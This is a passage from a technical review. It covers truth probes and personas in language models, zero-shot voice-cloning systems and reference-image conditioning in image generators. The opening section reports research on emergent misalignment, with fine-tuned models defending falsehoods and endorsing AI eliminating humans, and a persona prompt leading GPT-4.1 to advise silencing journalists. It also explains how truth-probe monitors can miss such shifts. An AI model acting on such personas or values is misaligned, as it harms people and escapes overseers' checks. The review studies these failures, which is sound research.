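margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

For each question *q*, φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer and *a*⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers as more factual.

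The margin turned negative when a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and showed the model giving two wrong answers. Apparently, that probe picked out whichever answer suited the conversation. The researchers therefore trained a more robust probe that also had to work on opposite day. It still reversed when the model had claimed to be conscious or praised the spiritual power of chakras throughout a conversation, but only for questions on those subjects. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 78% to zero, while it still got 95% of general science questions right.

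In another prompt, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect than a conversation in which the model itself had claimed to be conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing at that moment and not a change of belief.

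Sturgeon and colleagues may have found smaller changes because their biographical facts didn't mention the aether. In the conversations about consciousness and chakras, the model had already argued for the claims that were later tested. A model playing Darwin might also show a reversal if it had defended the aether for several turns. The position at which the activations were read is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's turn but got similar results when they moved the statement into the model's turn.

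A change in a truth score is therefore weak evidence that a model has realised a persona, since the score can reverse when the speaker changes. The case for a deeper change is stronger in emergent misalignment, where the shift is in the weights and appears without a character in the prompt. Even there, the behavioural tests are inconclusive, because the misaligned models also defended ordinary falsehoods, such as false claims about geography, at high rates, although the truth scores of those claims hardly moved in Llama. Some of the models' persistence must therefore come from a general tendency to defend claims.

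### Harm from a persona that is only played

A model can act on a harmful claim without representing it as true. In the Voldemort experiment, a system prompt was enough to make GPT-4.1 advise a leader on silencing journalists. System prompts were among the methods that barely affected truth representations in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, though the characters and models differed. Following harmful advice is no safer when the model is only playing a character.

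Truth probes may also miss harm that comes from values. In the misaligned version of Qwen 3 8B, truth scores fell slightly, by 0.10, for a group of test statements that included the claim that an AI should eliminate humans to free up resources. Yet the model defended false claims of every kind at high rates. In Llama, truth scores for statements endorsing violence rose by only 0.03. A developer who checked only truth scores would have missed much of the change in both models.

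If a model still represents a character's false claims as false, a monitor could in principle use a probe to detect them. Lampinen and colleagues show that this could fail because the same probe can classify a false claim as factual after certain conversations. Steering is also unreliable, since pushing the activations in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

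### How far persona effects carry over

Even if a persona affects only what a model says, its answers could still form a stable pattern that holds across questions and prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this with 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one attribute in a short description of a person and measured how far the model's preference moved between two answers, in log odds. They did this for each base model and again after further training, then tried to predict the later effect *y* from the earlier effect *x*:

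*y* = *g* × *x*

Predictions that used a single multiplier *g* for all attributes accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the effects across seven pairs of models. Further training therefore kept much of the base model's pattern but changed its strength. This fits the claim by Marks and colleagues that later training mostly reuses characters the model already knows, although a similar pattern could survive for other reasons.

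A separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and task improved predictions on new questions by up to 3.1 percentage points. But these multipliers were specific to the model. Multipliers taken from another pair of models, with only their overall strength adjusted, predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made the old multipliers less useful, and fitting new ones worked better in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often didn't make them less useful. Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable", so anyone who measures a persona with one wording should measure it again with another.

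Descriptions are even less useful for imitating a particular person. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how well models predicted each person's responses. They then put a question-and-answer interview before each transcript, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers usually consider even 0.2 small.

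Fine-tuning one model on human choices from an earlier collection of experiments improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations, so the models had room to improve. The interviews may have added so little because each transcript covers a whole session, so when the model predicts a choice, its input already includes the participant's earlier ones. If so, a person's own decisions are more useful to the model than a list of facts about them. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's predictions when it is given only the interview with its predictions when it is given only the earlier choices.

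## How a short recording sets the voice of synthetic speech

Zero-shot voice cloning copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. Engineers call it "zero-shot" because the system adapts while running and needs no further training. According to King, the term "voice cloning" probably began with researchers who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

### From recording to sound

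Many of today's systems follow a pattern that VALL-E set in 2023. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, treated speech as a kind of text that a language model could continue. VALL-E works in five steps:

1. An audio codec called EnCodec turns the recording into 75 frames a second. Each frame consists of eight codes, and each code is one of 1,024 possibilities, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes.
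2. The system converts the recording's transcript and the new text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and joins them into one sequence.
3. A language model receives these phonemes and the first code of every frame in the recording. It then adds one code at a time, as if the speaker had carried on talking.
4. A second model fills in the other seven codes of each new frame, again with the recording as a reference.
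5. The codec's decoder turns the finished frames into sound.

The first code in a frame gives a rough version of the sound, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. The first model works one code at a time because people speak at different speeds, which makes it hard to predict how many frames a given speaker will need. It learns the probability of the new codes *c*, given the phonemes *x* and the recording's codes *r*:

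*p*(*c* | *x*, *r*) = Π *p*(*c*ₜ | *r*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Each new code depends on the recording and on all the codes already generated, so the system's own output becomes a further example of the voice.

VALL-E's first model learns to predict the next code in 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. Training doesn't mark which part of a recording to imitate, but the same person usually speaks throughout a clip, so the opening serves as an example for the rest. A model that picks up the voice from the opening will predict later codes better than one that assumes an average voice. Memorising a few voices would not help much with so many speakers in the data.

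The same reasoning applies to anything else that stays constant through a clip, such as an echoing room or an angry tone. The training objective does not separate the speaker from the surroundings. This would explain why Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E kept the recording's emotion and reverberation as well as the voice. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a successor that uses the same procedure but generates the first codes in groups.

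A codec has to round every sound to an entry in a fixed list, which limits how much of a voice it can preserve. Many newer systems therefore use continuous frames, which are lists of numbers that can take any value. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open speech model that represents each second of speech as 25 frames of 64 numbers. It generates four frames at a time, so a three-second recording takes up about 19 steps. One language model mainly handles content and rhythm, a second restores acoustic detail, a diffusion model generates the frames, and a decoder turns them into sound. If the user supplies a transcript with the recording, VoxCPM2 can continue the recording as VALL-E does. It can also work from the recording alone, with optional instructions about the style of delivery.

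More detail in the frames doesn't always give a better copy. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tenlai-TTS 2.0*, showed this with a system from Tencent that adds random noise to its continuous frames. The noise limits how much information each frame can carry:

*C* = (*D*/2) × log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits

Here *D* is the number of values in a frame, which is 384, and σ is the strength of the noise. At 25 frames a second, a σ of 0.5 allows up to 11.1 kilobits a second, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in systems that use one code per frame. Reducing σ to 0.2 raised the limit to 22.6 kilobits a second. When the system only encoded and decoded English recordings, this change raised similarity to the original speaker from 0.897 to 0.923. But in cloned English speech, similarity fell from 0.745 to 0.697, and word errors increased. The language model has to predict the frames, and frames that carried more information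 were harder to predict.

### Three routes for the voice

VALL-E relies on attention to the recording, so both of its models can also pick up the parts that the user may not want.

Other systems send a speaker embedding, the vector that summarises a voice, directly to the component that generates the sound. According to *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), this component in dots.tts is a separate acoustic head, which generates audio frames from the language model's activations, the earlier frames and the speaker embedding. The language model receives only a summary of the earlier audio, with most of the acoustic detail removed. The developers found that they had to keep this detail away from the language model to make generation stable, because small errors in continuous frames can build up over long outputs.

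*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) describes how CosyVoice2's language model predicts a single stream of tokens that mainly represents what the speaker says. A second model converts this stream into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency over time. The second model also receives the tokens and spectrogram of the reference recording, so it can copy the texture of a voice even if the language model's tokens don't capture it.

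A system can use all these routes at once. In Tenlai-TTS 2.0, a user can choose which of three parts receive the recording, which allowed Gao and colleagues to compare them directly:

| Parts that receive the recording | Words wrong | Similarity to speaker | Match in speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, acoustic head and decoder | 6.01% | 0.758 | 0.832 |
| Acoustic head and decoder | 3.59% | 0.766 | 0.829 |
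| Decoder only | 2.99% | 0.756 | 0.827 |

The last column is the correlation between the speed of the recording and that of the output. Withholding the recording from the language model hardly affected the likeness but cut word errors by 40%, so continuing someone's speech seems to make the model more likely to get the words wrong. But because all three conditions used the speaker embedding, the experiment can't show how much of the voice came from the recording and how much from the embedding.

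The speaking rate still matched when only the decoder received the recording, which is odd because the decoder doesn't determine how long the speech lasts. The embedding may carry some information about pace. King thinks speaker vectors mostly miss a person's habits of rhythm, but average speed is a much cruder property.

### Where an edit changes the voice

Zheng and colleagues traced the voice through VoxCPM2 by editing its activations. They worked on the second of its language models, which has eight layers and restores acoustic detail. Using recordings of 30 people, they first trained probes to identify the speaker from the activations at the positions holding the reference recording. The probes were right at least 94% of the time at every layer tested, compared with about 3% for guessing.

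The researchers then tried to turn one speaker into another. For each of 60 pairs, they ran the model on a recording of speaker A and on one of speaker B, with the same text to read, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

*d* = *h*_B − *h*_A

Adding *d* at the positions of A's recording replaces A's activations there with B's, after an adjustment for length. A pair counted as moved if the output became more similar to B and was closer to B than to A.

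| Layer edited | Probe accuracy | Change in similarity to B | Pairs moved to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.7% | +0.326 | 60 of 60 |
| Fourth | 96.3% | +0.227 | 52 of 60 |
| Eighth (last) | 97.0% | 0.000 | 0 of 60 |

The researchers also tried equally large edits in other directions and at other positions. At the first layer, none of these edits moved more than one pair. An edit at right angles to *d* reduced the output's similarity to A by 0.195, but also slightly reduced its similarity to B. The successful edits barely changed the word error rate.

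Listeners given a new clip of speaker B for comparison also preferred the first-layer edit, choosing it over the last-layer edit in 76% of trials and over the edit at right angles in 72%. They rated the edited speech only 0.12 points less natural than the unedited speech, on a scale from −3 to +3. A second speaker-recognition program, not used in the main scoring, classified 55 of the 60 pairs as moved by the first-layer edit and none as moved by the last-layer edit.

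The results follow from how VoxCPM2 passes information along. Its diffusion model reads only the last position in the sequence, after the final layer. Information stored at the recording's positions can reach that position only through attention. After an edit at the first layer, seven more layers can carry the change to the last position and store new keys and values for later steps to use. No attention follows the final layer, so no later step reads an edit made after that layer at the recording's positions.

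The zero at the last layer is therefore almost guaranteed by the setup. A smaller test at the sixth layer is more informative, because edits there shifted the voice in none of 25 pairs even though two layers of attention still followed. The other positions may already have picked up the voice by then, much as the text positions in FLUX.2 pick up a drawing style in its early layers. The probes support this, since their accuracy at positions that held no audio rose from 22% at the first layer to 90% at the last.

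Although the last position in the sequence connects directly to the diffusion model, editing it at the final layer moved only 7 of the 60 pairs. Edits to this position also raised the word error rate by 10 to 13 percentage points at each layer tested. To keep all the edits the same size, the researchers had to apply the full change to that one position, which may be why the edits damaged the words more than they changed the voice.

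In dots.tts, the same kind of edit to the language model did not move the voice from speaker A to speaker B in any of the 60 pairs, at any of three layers. Edits at the first layer lowered similarity to A by 0.197, and a speech recogniser got 48% of the words wrong, but the output came no closer to B. The acoustic head was still receiving A's speaker embedding, which edits to the language model could not change. Disabling that embedding removed almost all likeness to A.

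That collapse is unlikely to be just a reaction to unfamiliar input, because dots.tts was trained with the speaker embedding left out half the time. Still, it shows only that the voice depends on the embedding, not whether the embedding is enough to set it. Zheng and colleagues did not report what happens when the head receives B's embedding instead, which would test this. In 21Codec, such a swap did change the speaker. Anyone who wants to stop a system from cloning a particular person also needs to know which route carries the voice, since blocking a different route could leave the voice intact.

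### Which properties can change on their own

These edits replaced one whole voice with another. To change a single property, such as pitch, and leave the rest alone, researchers need a narrower direction in the activations. Diwan and colleagues looked for such directions in six voice-cloning models by training sparse autoencoders on their language models. They tested how well the resulting features could predict 55 properties that software can measure and 21 that people had labelled. For each measured property, they then strengthened or weakened the two most predictive features while the model was speaking. In Qwen3-TTS, the model they studied most closely, the results were:

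| Property | Reading it from the features | Steering it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Works with two features | Large change |
| Energy (loudness) | Works with two features | Large change |
| Noise | Works | Large change towards noisier speech |
| Gender | Works with two features | Not among the ten largest changes |
| Accent | Works, but needs many features | Mostly small change |
| Emotion | Less consistent | Mostly small change |

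How well the researchers could read a property was a poor predictor of how well they could steer it. Across the 55 properties, the correlation was about 0.2 in Qwen3-TTS and close to zero in two models from the Fish family. For example, two features were enough to predict the length of an utterance, but steering them barely changed the length. With enough random directions, the researchers could also predict many properties well, but steering along those directions had almost no effect.

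Stronger steering also changed more of the properties that the researchers wanted to preserve, and it sometimes made the speech less clear or less natural. Some of these side effects are unavoidable, because noisier speech is bound to score worse for quality. In Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models, the method with the fewest side effects used a difference of averages, as persona vectors do. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, that method needs labelled examples. In a sixth model, Higgs TTS 3, steering with sparse-autoencoder features severely damaged the speech.

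A constant push in Qwen3-TTS could also build up, so that the pitch kept climbing as the model spoke. Diwan and colleagues had to fade the push out over each utterance. They suggest that the model may represent pitch from moment to moment rather than as one setting for the whole utterance.

Features from CosyVoice2's language model predicted energy and the balance of frequencies less well than features from the other models did. This fits CosyVoice2's design, because its second stage can take these properties directly from the reference spectrogram. If it does, steering the language model would affect them less, and CosyVoice2 did respond less to steering on average than Qwen3-TTS or the Fish models.

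*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of CosyVoice3 that found a feature for the speed of speech, reports larger effects. Strengthening one feature raised the probability of laughter, as judged by a classifier, from about 2% to 79%. Steering another in one direction raised the probability that a classifier labelled the voice male from 63% to 94%, and steering it in the other direction lowered it to 6%. This worked whether the reference recording was of a man or a woman, so steering can override the recording in this respect. But the researchers picked these three features after testing a set of candidates, so the results show that a few properties separate well in this model, not that most do.

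Some of the difficulty begins in the codec, before any language model is involved. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) altered features in the frames of five codecs and decoded the result. They could shift gender in both directions more reliably than age or accent. Making older speakers sound younger worked in all five codecs, but the reverse was less consistent. The best codec raised the predicted age of young adults only to 52. Turning a South Asian accent into a North American one was easier than the reverse.

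The changes generally increased word errors and lowered the predicted quality of the speech. The researchers conclude that their features do not fully isolate a speaker's traits from the rest of the sound. They used classifiers to assess all the changes in gender, age and accent, so it is unclear how convincing people would find them.

### What else the recording passes on

A cloning model can represent the circumstances of a recording as well as the speaker. Diwan and colleagues had Gemini listen to clips that strongly activated each feature in one layer of Qwen3-TTS and describe what the clips had in common. The descriptions of 684 features passed automatic checks. Of the first 92 to pass, 72 described types of voice, such as a male narrator or a gravelly podcast host. These voice features usually responded to many people, and the median across all 684 features was 26 speakers. Other features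 responded to reverberation, background music, coughs or throat clearing.

These features may cause unwanted transfer, but nobody has yet shown that they carry a room's echo into the output. The descriptions are also only approximate. When people judged whether a description fit a clip, their answers matched the feature 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gao and colleagues measured how closely the output of five systems followed the recording's pitch, volume and speaking rate. The correlation between recording and output was 0.77 to 0.97 for pitch, depending on the system and the test, and 0.81 to 0.95 for volume. Speaking rate carried over less well, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.43 in the main English test. A quiet recording tends to produce a quiet clone, but the recording can be quiet because of the microphone or the speaker's distance from it rather than how the person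 speaks.

The three systems that use continuous frames followed speed and volume more closely than the two that use codes. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that continuous frames allow more detailed cloning. This could also make it harder to copy a voice without also copying the recording conditions.

A cloned voice can also lose some of the speaker's manner while still sounding like the speaker. Tenlai-TTS 2.0 has a guidance setting that exaggerates the effect of the text and voice inputs on each generated frame. When the researchers raised it from 0.5 to 2, word errors fell from 7.1% to 5.5%, but the match in speaking rate also fell, from 0.87 to 0.72. Similarity to the speaker hardly changed, from 0.764 to 0.752. A developer who tuned the system by word errors and similarity alone would not notice that the clone matched the speaker's pace less closely.

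### Choosing the clip

People who clone a voice usually have to choose a few seconds from a longer recording. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, tested how much this choice matters. They took a 30-second stretch from each of more than 1,500 YouTube recordings and cut it into 19 overlapping clips of 3, 5 or 10 seconds. Cloning models then read five sentences three times each in the voice from every clip, and a speech recogniser counted the errors.

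The usual advice is to pick the clip that sounds best, which in practice means the one with the highest score from a program that predicts how natural speech sounds. Turetzky and Adi compared this rule with a small network that they had trained on the results of earlier cloning. The network ranks clips from their audio alone, without generating any speech. They also tried each clip on 12 test outputs and chose the one that performed best. These are the reductions in word error rate on 400 new recordings, in percentage points, compared with a random clip:

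| Cloning model | Highest quality score | Trained network | Trying out every clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, small | 0.83 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-TTS, large | 0.28 | 1.49 | 1.86 |
| F5-TTS | 0.97 | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| Chatterbox | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The network's choices cut word errors by 32% in the small Qwen3-TTS and by 43% in F5-TTS. The advantage over the quality rule in Qwen3-TTS held with a second, unrelated speech recogniser. A listening test with seven people found no clear difference between the two methods in clarity or naturalness, but the test used one output per clip, and in most cases neither output contained an error.

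What makes a clip good depends partly on how the model uses it. Clips that ended in silence gave clearer speech in both versions of Qwen3-TTS and in F5-TTS, as did clips that a speech recogniser could transcribe with confidence. Neither property mattered in Chatterbox, the only one of the four models that doesn't use a transcript of the clip. A model that joins the transcript to the new text has to find where the clip's speech ends and the new speech starts. A clip that breaks off in the middle of a word, or has a faulty transcript, may make this harder. These effects were weak, and no single property had a correlation with clarity of more than about 0.17.

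Rankings of the clips by similarity to the speaker differed much less between the four models than rankings by clarity. After a correction for random variation, the correlations between the models' rankings were 0.68 to 0.88 for similarity. For clarity, the correlation was 0.64 between the two versions of Qwen3-TTS but no more than 0.08 between Chatterbox and any other model. Longer clips increased similarity in every model. In the small Qwen3-TTS, for example, the average rose from 0.556 with 3-second clips to 0.650 with 10-second clips.

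The clip that gives the clearest speech is not necessarily the one that gives the best likeness. The network's choices improved clarity but left likeness almost unchanged. The two goals conflicted more in a separate test, where Turetzky and Adi added noise to some of the clips. The quality rule picked a clean clip 79% of the time, compared with 31% for the network, and gave more natural speech and a better likeness. The network's choices still led to fewer word errors.

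## How a reference image sets style and subject in generated pictures

A user might give an image model a watercolour of a cat to get a train painted in the same style, without the cat, or a photograph of a friend to get a new picture with the same face but probably not the same background. The model receives an image in both cases, and what it copies depends partly on how its designers connected the reference to the new picture. Unlike DreamBooth, the systems described here need no further training for each new reference.

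### A separate channel for the reference

IP-Adapter, which Hu Ye and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets an existing text-to-image model take a picture as part of its prompt. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that give similar vectors to a picture and a matching caption. A small network converts CLIP's vector for the reference into four tokens. The diffusion model reads these by cross-attention, in which the queries come from the picture in progress and the keys and values come from elsewhere. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, write the result as

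output = Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) + λ × Attention(*Q*, *K*′, *V*′)

where *K* and *V* come from the text, *K*′ and *V*′ come from the reference, and λ sets the reference's strength. At λ = 0, the model works as it did without the adapter.

The shares add up to one within each attention operation, so every patch of the new picture takes in a weighted average of the reference's values, even if nothing in the reference is relevant to that patch. The single number λ also controls everything the reference contributes, including its style, objects and layout. In *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) raised λ from 0.2 to 0.4, and more of the reference's content appeared in the output. At lower settings, some pictures hardly took on the style.

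They then tested what the reference contributes at different points in the process. When they supplied it only in the early denoising steps, it mainly affected layout and colour. In the last steps, it mainly affected texture and fine detail. The deep blocks of the network picked up objects and layout from the reference, and the shallow ones picked up texture. The researchers therefore replaced λ with a separate weight for each step *t* and block *l*:

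λₜₗ = λₜ × λₗ

They set the block weight λₗ to 0.1 in the deepest blocks and 0.7 in the shallowest. In a user study of six methods, theirs received 29.2% of the points, while ordinary IP-Adapter received 8.4%. But their method also steered the model away from a written description of the reference's content, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the block weights.

### Sharing attention with the reference

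StyleAligned, which Amir Hertz and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no adapter to train. The model processes the reference alongside the new picture, and patches of the new picture attend to the reference's patches as well as to one another. Mikaeili, Patashnik and colleagues (2026), in *Untwisting RoPE*, give the inputs to this shared attention as

*Q* = *Q̃*ₙₑᵥᵥ

*K* = [*K̃*ₙₑᵥᵥ, *s* × *K*ᵣₑf]

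*V* = [*V*ₙₑᵥᵥ, *V*ᵣₑf]

The square brackets join two lists, and *s* sets the strength of the reference. The tilde marks queries and keys that the system has adjusted to have the same mean μ and spread σ as the reference's:

*x̃* = σ(ref) × [*x* − μ(new)] / σ(new) + μ(ref)

This makes it easier for queries from one picture to match keys from the other.

For each patch of the new picture, the shares given to patches of both pictures now add up to one, so a patch with no good match in the reference can take very little from it. The new picture can also draw on every patch of the reference instead of a four-token summary, which helps it copy fine texture but can make it copy the shape of an object too. *Only-Style* (Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2025) shows a set of pictures in the style of a vintage poster of a car. With StyleAligned, parts of the car appeared in pictures of other things.

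### One stream for text, reference and output

FLUX.2 has neither a separate channel nor an add-on for sharing attention. It applies ordinary attention to the single sequence that holds the text, reference and new picture:

output = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

Here softmax turns match scores into shares, and *d* is the number of entries in each query. The early blocks use separate weights for text and pictures, while the later blocks use the same weights for both. The design doesn't specify how a colour or a face should get from the reference to the output.

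Ge and colleagues traced the routes with 2,875 edits. The model had to carry over a style in 900 of them, carry over a colour in 320, place a person in a new scene in 140, add an object to a scene in 789 and remove one in 726. In a typical colour edit, the instruction was for a chair "in this color" and the reference was a plain coloured square. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged each result with a yes or no.

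Besides blocking attention to the reference and copying text activations from one edit into another, the researchers decoded the text positions. They took the activations there partway through an edit and fed them into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference, to see what picture came out. These are the results for colour, style and personal identity:

| Test | Colour | Style | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
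| Visible when decoding the text positions | 100% | 91.8% | 0% |
| Lost when the text can't attend to the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Lost when the new picture can't attend to the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Transferred by copying all text positions | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Transferred by copying only the padding | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0% |
| Transferred by copying only the instruction | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

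Colour, like style, evidently passes through the text positions. Most of the information about both is in the padding, the wordless tokens that bring a short instruction up to a standard length. Blocking only the padding from attending to the reference removed the colour in 70.0% of edits and the style in 62.9%, less often than blocking all the text did. The instruction's own tokens may carry some of this information when the padding can't.

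The text positions also contained general information about the scene. When the instruction was to add a traffic cone to a picture of a parking garage, the decoded picture showed a cone in a different parking garage. The judge found some recognisable aspect of the reference in 76.8% of the decoded pictures for added objects and 69.0% for removed ones. Decoded pictures of people kept broad traits such as apparent ethnicity, but not the particular face.

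The evidence that a face takes the direct route is less clear. Decoding can't prove that the text positions lack a face, because a model working from text alone may be unable to draw a particular person even if those positions describe one. In the copying test, the second edit still had its own reference photograph, so the new picture could take the face directly from that photograph. The blocking test is more informative, since identity disappeared in 76.7% of edits when the new picture couldn't attend to the reference. But identity also disappeared in 45.6% when only the text was cut off, although Ge and colleagues write that this cut barely changes identity.

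The true gap may be even smaller, because the judge had to answer "no" when it couldn't tell. When the text was cut off, the judge decided whether the identity had gone, so a "no" counted as the identity surviving. When the new picture was cut off, it decided whether the identity had survived, so a "no" counted as a loss. Unclear cases would therefore make the two figures look further apart. For colour and style, the same bias would work against the researchers' conclusion. A face seems to pass mainly, but not only, by the direct route, so when a subject changes over repeated edits, the cause could lie in either route.

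Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found a similar use of nearly empty tokens in Alibaba's Qwen-Image when it worked from text alone. Its prompts end with five tokens that only mark the chat format. Replacing their initial activations with an average over 100 prompts hardly changed most pictures. Inside the image model, however, these tokens came to carry the kind of object to draw. The object vanished when the researchers stopped the tokens from attending to the picture, but not when they stopped them from attending to the prompt's words, so the object's identity must have passed from the words into the picture and then into the format tokens. This test used very simple prompts, such as "An apple", and a single denoising step.

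The engineers of Qwen-Image-Edit built in a division like the one FLUX.2 developed through training alone. According to Ge and colleagues, Qwen-Image-Edit sends the reference image through one encoder for its meaning and another for its exact appearance. Ge and colleagues tested only FLUX.2, so other single-stream models could divide the work differently.

### Why a new picture can duplicate the reference

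Simply adding StyleAligned's shared attention to a newer model can fail badly. When Mikaeili and colleagues tried it in FLUX.1-dev, with a wooden statue of a bull as the reference and a prompt for a giraffe in the same style, the model produced almost the same bull. They call this reference copying and trace it to how the model represents position.

The older image models that StyleAligned was built for don't use position codes in their attention layers. FLUX does. Before comparing a query with a key, it splits each into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the patch's place in the picture. If the two patches are Δ steps apart along one axis, pair *d* adds this much to their match:

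‖*q*‖ × ‖*k*‖ × cos(α + Δθ)

Here ‖*q*‖ and ‖*k*‖ are the lengths of the two pairs, and α is the angle between them before rotation, which reflects how similar the patches' contents are. The frequency θ ranges across pairs from 1 radian per step down to about 1/10,000. A small shift in position changes the match a great deal at a high frequency but barely changes it at a low one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a patch of the new picture should become a cat's ear. The reference has an ear three steps away, but only background at the same place. Take one pair with a frequency of 1 and another with a frequency of 0.01, all with a length of 1. Let α be 0 for the ear, a perfect match in content, and 60° for the background. The contributions are:

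| | Ear, three steps away | Background, same place |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency pair | cos(3) = −0.99 | cos(60°) = 0.50 |
| Low-frequency pair | cos(0.03) = 1.00 | cos(60°) = 0.50 |
| Total | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Total with high × 0.2 and low × 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.85 |

Without correction, the background gets more weight than the ear, although the ear is a better match in content. When this happens all over the picture, each patch takes its information from the matching position in the reference, and the result is a copy. The preference for nearby patches keeps local details coherent within a single picture, but it leads to copying when two pictures share one set of coordinates.

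The last row of the table shows the remedy. Mikaeili and colleagues multiply each pair in the reference's keys by

*s*(*d*) = *s*ₕᵢgₕ + (*s*ₗₒᵥᵥ − *s*ₕᵢgₕ) × *u*²

where *u* runs from 0 for the highest frequency to 1 for the lowest. They choose *s*ₕᵢgₕ below 1 and *s*ₗₒᵥᵥ above 1, and raise both during denoising so that the new picture can settle its structure before it takes on fine texture. A higher *s*ₕᵢgₕ preserves more of the reference's pose, which gives the user some control over how much structure to copy.

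Simpler fixes didn't work. Restricting shared attention to the later denoising steps still left some copying. Switching off the position codes for the reference produced visible faults, and weakening the low frequencies instead of the high ones did not prevent copying. This last result is good evidence for the explanation because it shows that the choice of frequencies matters, not just the weakening of the reference.

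AlignedGen instead shifts the reference's coordinates sideways, as though it were placed beside the new picture. This prevents direct copying, but the model may then treat the two as one wide scene and continue objects from one into the other. In one example, the Tower of Pisa appeared in a picture of a beach. Copying also returned at regular intervals when the researchers increased the reference's weight. One would expect this from the formula, because a cosine repeats. At a frequency of 1, patches about six steps apart match almost as well as patches in the same place.

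In a user study, 25 people ranked the results of five methods on 20 examples, with three points for first place. The frequency method averaged 2.40 points, AlignedGen 1.26, StyleAligned 0.74 and IP-Adapter 0.44. The rest of the evidence is sample pictures and attention maps, so it is unclear how often some copying remains. The researchers also didn't test FLUX.2, which was trained to use reference pictures and may have learned to avoid the problem.

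### Measuring content leakage

Reference copying is an extreme form of content leakage. Partial leaks, in which only part of the reference's subject appears in the new picture, are more common but harder to count. For example, a hat from the reference may appear in a portrait of someone who should not be wearing one.

Aravanis and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. They first computed the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the name of the reference's subject. To interpret this score, they also found its natural limits. Pictures made without a reference scored 0.21, and pictures meant to show the subject scored 0.28. StyleAligned scored 0.231, or 30% of the way from no leakage to a full picture of the wrong subject.

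CLIP can miss small details, so they also asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each picture had any visual features of the reference's subject. LLaVA found none in 47.0% of StyleAligned's pictures and none in 70.3% of pictures made without a reference. Leakage was impossible without a reference, so the features it reported in the other almost 30% of those pictures were false alarms or chance resemblances. Any leakage rate measured this way needs to be compared with the rate for pictures made without a reference.

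Style scores have a related problem. Researchers often measure style by how similar the new picture is to the reference, but copying the reference's subject also raises that similarity. Aravanis and colleagues point out that DINO, a network they used to measure style, gives higher scores to pictures with leakage. A method that removes leakage can then seem to lose style even when the style hasn't changed.

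### Weakening the subject's patches

StyleAligned's strength *s* applies to the whole reference. Only-Style, by Aravanis and colleagues, reduces only the influence of the reference's subject. It uses the model's attention to the subject's name to find the patches that show the subject, then multiplies the keys of those patches by a number α between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the keys by α shrinks the differences between their match scores. Suppose one patch of the reference's car matches a query with a score of 4 and another with a score of 0. Attention shares grow exponentially with the score, so the first patch gets e⁴, or about 55, times the share of the second. With α = 0.5, the first score falls to 2 and the ratio to e², or about 7. The new picture then draws on a broader average of the car's patches, so it may still pick up the car's colours and texture but is less likely to reproduce a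 headlight.

The right α varies from picture to picture, so Only-Style searches for the highest value at which it detects no leakage. It compares each patch of a half-finished picture with the reference's subject and the intended subject, and counts it as leakage if any patch resembles the reference's subject clearly more. The search requires generating four half-finished pictures and one complete one, which takes about a minute and a half on the researchers' hardware, compared with 29 seconds for StyleAligned.

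| Method | Similarity to the reference's subject | No trace of the subject, according to LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| StyleAligned | 0.231 | 47.0% |
| Fixed α of 0.9 | 0.219 | 60.3% |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 0.214 | 66.3% |
| Only-Style (adaptive α) | 0.215 | 68.3% |
| No reference | 0.210 | 70.3% |

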